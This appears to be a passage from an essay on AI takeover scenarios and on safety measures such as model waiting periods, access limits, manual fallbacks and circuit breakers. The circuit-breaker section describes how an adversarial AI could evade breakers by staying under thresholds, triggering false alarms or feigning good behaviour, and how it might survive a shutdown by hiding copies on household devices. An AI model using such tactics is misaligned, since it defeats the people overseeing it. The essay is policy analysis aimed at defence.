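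The first argument for a single axis is simplicity. Each new axis multiplies the number of possible types, and most of them will have no story to illustrate them. If each of the three variables in the 2021 classification had two values, there would be eight types. Adding onset would make sixteen, but there are only seven stories. A commenter on the survey was building a scenario map from a list of features with three or four values each. Without likelihood estimates, the map produced tens of millions of combinations.

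Much of what else has to be true in a story also depends on takeoff speed. The follow-up to the 2021 classification argues that a jump in capabilities leaves people no time to respond, so a story with a jump needs no other reason for their failure to respond. A story without a jump needs a reason why companies keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often despite warning signs, so it usually has to assume stronger competitive pressure. But its systems can be less capable when they take over, because people have already put them in charge of factories and other resources.

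A reader of Critch's stories observed that the ones with a fast takeoff have a moment when the systems turn against people, whereas the Production Web requires people to keep failing to coordinate for years. This suggests that takeoff speed and onset speed are correlated, as does the tendency of faster technological progress to speed up any harm that spreads through technology. If the correlation were strong enough, onset speed would add little to a classification that already included takeoff speed.

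There isn't good evidence that takeoff speed strongly predicts how fast a catastrophe unfolds. In the Flash Economy scenario, AI systems can turn against people's interests within months but take much longer to make the Earth uninhabitable. Part II of "What Failure Looks Like" requires years of competitive pressure before a sudden collapse. A jump in capabilities may be a good guide to how a catastrophe becomes possible but a poor guide to how long it lasts.

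The stronger argument against an onset axis is that U is hard to estimate. Few of the stories give enough detail to measure it, three of the seven placements in the grid are doubtful, and the estimate can depend on what counts as the first large-scale harm. But without the axis, readers who see only "slow" will tend to guess the onset speed, and for Part II they will probably guess wrong.

If people use a classification to judge how much time they would have once harm began, a second axis for onset speed is therefore worth the extra complexity. A takeoff axis alone is enough for comparing what stories assume about technology and competition, as long as the label is "slow takeoff" rather than just "slow".

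## Which safety measures act on which speed

Some safety proposals would slow takeoff, others would keep AI systems from getting dangerous access, and others would limit how quickly a failure spreads. A measure that does one of these well may do little for the others.

### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would initially have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. He rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might get ahead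 and because he thinks companies can build AI safely.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a wait could work. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model, which starts the clock. Until time runs out, the company may use that version only for safety testing. It may keep training the model, because a ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

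The wait would lengthen takeoff duration (D), but probably not by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose the new model makes research 3 times as fast and the old one 2.5 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. These losses add up slowly over successive models. Amodei had argued in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

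Part of the delay would come before takeoff rather than during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The gap between those two milestones would grow by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

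Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this wait and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lifland estimates delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

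Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the plan's assumption that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Lifland welcomes the wait but wants a longer one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint and called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

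If the main danger is a sudden onset, the wait leaves a large gap, because it restricts the use of a new model for AI research but not its use by banks, hospitals or power companies. A bank could connect the model to its payment system on the day of release, two months before Anthropic's researchers could use it for AI research. Only the other parts of Amodei's plan, such as outside testing, could prevent that.

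### A delay until 2040

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He thinks it would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that bans runaway intelligence explosions and that each side can verify. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the extra decade is meant for solving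 alignment, sharing AI's benefits and keeping power from concentrating in a few hands.

A ten-year delay lengthens D by ten years only if all of it comes after human-level AI. In Plan A, much of the delay seems to come after that point, since only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states also applies to Plan A if one side can cheat. The plan's defence is that a secret project would gain little as long as the lawful projects had far more computing power. That defence is weaker for a stricter plan to dismantle the chip industry, because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might then be a real advantage. If China refused any deal, Lifland thinks the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing the race. Other critics object that a slowdown would delay useful inventions, and it could also cause a stock market crash.

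Plan A would give researchers far more time to prevent misalignment than a waiting period would, making every kind of catastrophe less likely. But a slower takeoff does not by itself make people less dependent on the same systems, and it may give that dependence more time to grow. If another 5% of power companies handed their control rooms to one AI model each year, a flaw in that model would affect 10% of them at the end of a two-year takeoff and 50% at the end of a ten-year one. In Plan A, a joint failure in 2036 would strike a country where few people still did the work machines had taken over. Spreading AI across more companies should help, as long as their models don't share the same flaw.

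### Limits on access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose limits on three things that people control even when they don't understand a model's abilities:

- *Deployment context* is the task and the setting together. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- *Affordances* are the means a system has to affect the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code.
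- *Permissions* are what people authorise it to do with those means. A system might have access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts but not to publish them.

Stix and colleagues propose that, before deploying a system, a company or government first decide whether a malfunction could have severe effects and spread before anyone could respond, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research. The company or government would then remove every affordance the task doesn't need, work out what harm the remaining ones could do, and grant the fewest permissions that still let the system do its job. The proposal would rule out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

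Limits on what an AI can do, such as preventing it from opening cloud accounts, could postpone the danger date if the AI needed extra computers to cause a catastrophe. The limits could also lengthen the unfolding time (U) if a review found that one system's failure would bring down others and engineers separated them. Monitoring and emergency plans act on the lag (L) instead.

Stix and colleagues expect competition to gradually erode such limits. More advanced systems may also persuade people to give them more access.

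A fast takeoff would make both problems worse. If capability doubled every month and a company reviewed its permissions every six months, by the end of each period its rules would govern a system 64 times as capable as the one it had assessed. Tight limits on AI research would reduce this problem by slowing takeoff. Amodei's waiting period is in effect such a limit, since it temporarily withholds permission for one use of a model.

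Limits on AI systems' permissions are weaker against a gradual loss of human influence in which every system does only what people allow. A company that replaces its staff with AI may give each system exactly the permissions it needs. No single permission causes the loss, so reviewers who check one system at a time would probably miss it.

### Variety and manual fallbacks

The most direct way to prevent a sudden collapse is to keep any one failure from disabling everything. A hospital group that divides its scheduling among three unrelated systems loses about a third of its capacity when one of them crashes. But three suppliers may all rent the same underlying model, and a fault in that model could disable all three systems at once. Using different models doesn't fully remove this risk, since even the least similar models in Tieman and Markou's study shared some failures.

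Manual fallbacks work even if every AI system fails, as long as people can still operate them. Gruetzemacher suggests that power stations should keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass, and that restarting a station should require two people to prove their identity in person. Other services could keep paper records and staff who know how to use them.

A slow takeoff can weaken these fallbacks. If only the staff who worked before automation know the manual procedure, and 10% of them leave each year, 81% remain after two years but only 35% after ten. Regular drills would prevent this, at the cost of paying people to practise work that machines normally do.

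Variety and fallbacks would not slow takeoff. They also might not help much against a superintelligence, because it could attack several different systems and the people who operate the fallbacks all at once.

### Circuit breakers

To stop a sudden fall, US stock exchanges automatically halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index drops too far below its previous day's close.

| Fall since the previous close | Length of the halt |
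| --- | --- |
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, trading on Tuesday would stop at 5,580, again at 5,220, and for the rest of the day at 4,800. Each of the first two thresholds can halt trading only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the normal close. The thresholds date from 2013. The older rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index for the first halt, and the fall in the 2010 flash crash was slightly smaller. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly.

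A trading halt gives people time to find buyers, check whether prices reflect real news, and restart trading programs that have shut themselves down. It has to be automatic because a crash can be over before people can meet to decide on a halt. Power grids and nuclear reactors have similar mechanisms that disconnect equipment or shut down the reaction when measurements leave a safe range.

Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for accidental losses of control over AI. A company could limit how many decisions its AI agents make per minute and cut them off from one another if they exceed that limit. A government could prepare to split up networks or shut down AI systems across an industry. If a breaker fails, the AI systems should disconnect rather than keep running.

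A circuit breaker suits an accidental cascade, in which each system's actions trigger the next system's. If selling by one trading program causes another to sell, halting both stops the cascade, and engineers can restart them once they have found the fault. An adversary, however, can adapt to the breaker. It might learn the thresholds and stay just below them, trigger false alarms until operators turn the breaker off, or behave well until the halted activity resumes.

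Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue AI might survive even a much longer shutdown. Before anyone acted against it, it could split a copy of itself among thousands of household devices and leave behind a simple program that read the news. When the news reported that governments were lifting the restrictions, the program would reassemble and restart the copy. Gruetzemacher therefore prefers to respond to an adversary with escalating measures that stay in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. These might begin with isolating one system and end with shutting down power across whole regions. The last steps could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would let them trigger automatically only in extreme cases, such as when people can no longer respond.

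Halts also do little against a gradual decline. A market that fell by 1% a day for 30 trading days would lose 26% of its value without reaching the first threshold of 7%, because each day's fall is measured from the previous day's close. Repeated halts can't remove a lasting cause either. In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days, but the S&P 500 still fell to about a third below its February peak as the pandemic spread. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to halt, because there is no agreed index to measure it.

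### Spending extra time on resilience

Supporters of a slower takeoff can reply that the extra time could go to more than alignment research. Governments could use it to separate critical systems, train operators and store food, which would make a sudden failure less damaging. In his September essay, Amodei includes using the time wisely as part of the case for slowing down. Gruetzemacher adds that resilience could deter a misaligned AI, because governments would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew people could survive it.

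Some evidence suggests that delay can lead to useful work. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said postponing Anthropic's next model let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. But Anthropic could fix its own software without persuading anyone else to pay. Protecting society requires changes at power companies, hospitals and food suppliers that gain little from preparing for a rare disaster. For at least a decade, researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

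The reply also assumes that resilience can grow faster than dependence. Suppose 100 essential services a year come to rely on AI, while engineers can build working fallbacks for only 60. After two years, 80 services have no fallback, and after ten years, 400 don't, so the slower takeoff leaves society more exposed. If engineers could build fallbacks for 100 services a year, they would keep up however long the takeoff lasted. Slower progress might reduce the number of services that switch to AI each year, but businesses could keep adopting existing models for years even if no better ones appeared.

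A four-month delay gives a company time to fix a lot of software, but not to build a power station or train a new generation of operators. Plan A's ten years would be enough for both if governments started early and kept paying during years when nothing went wrong.
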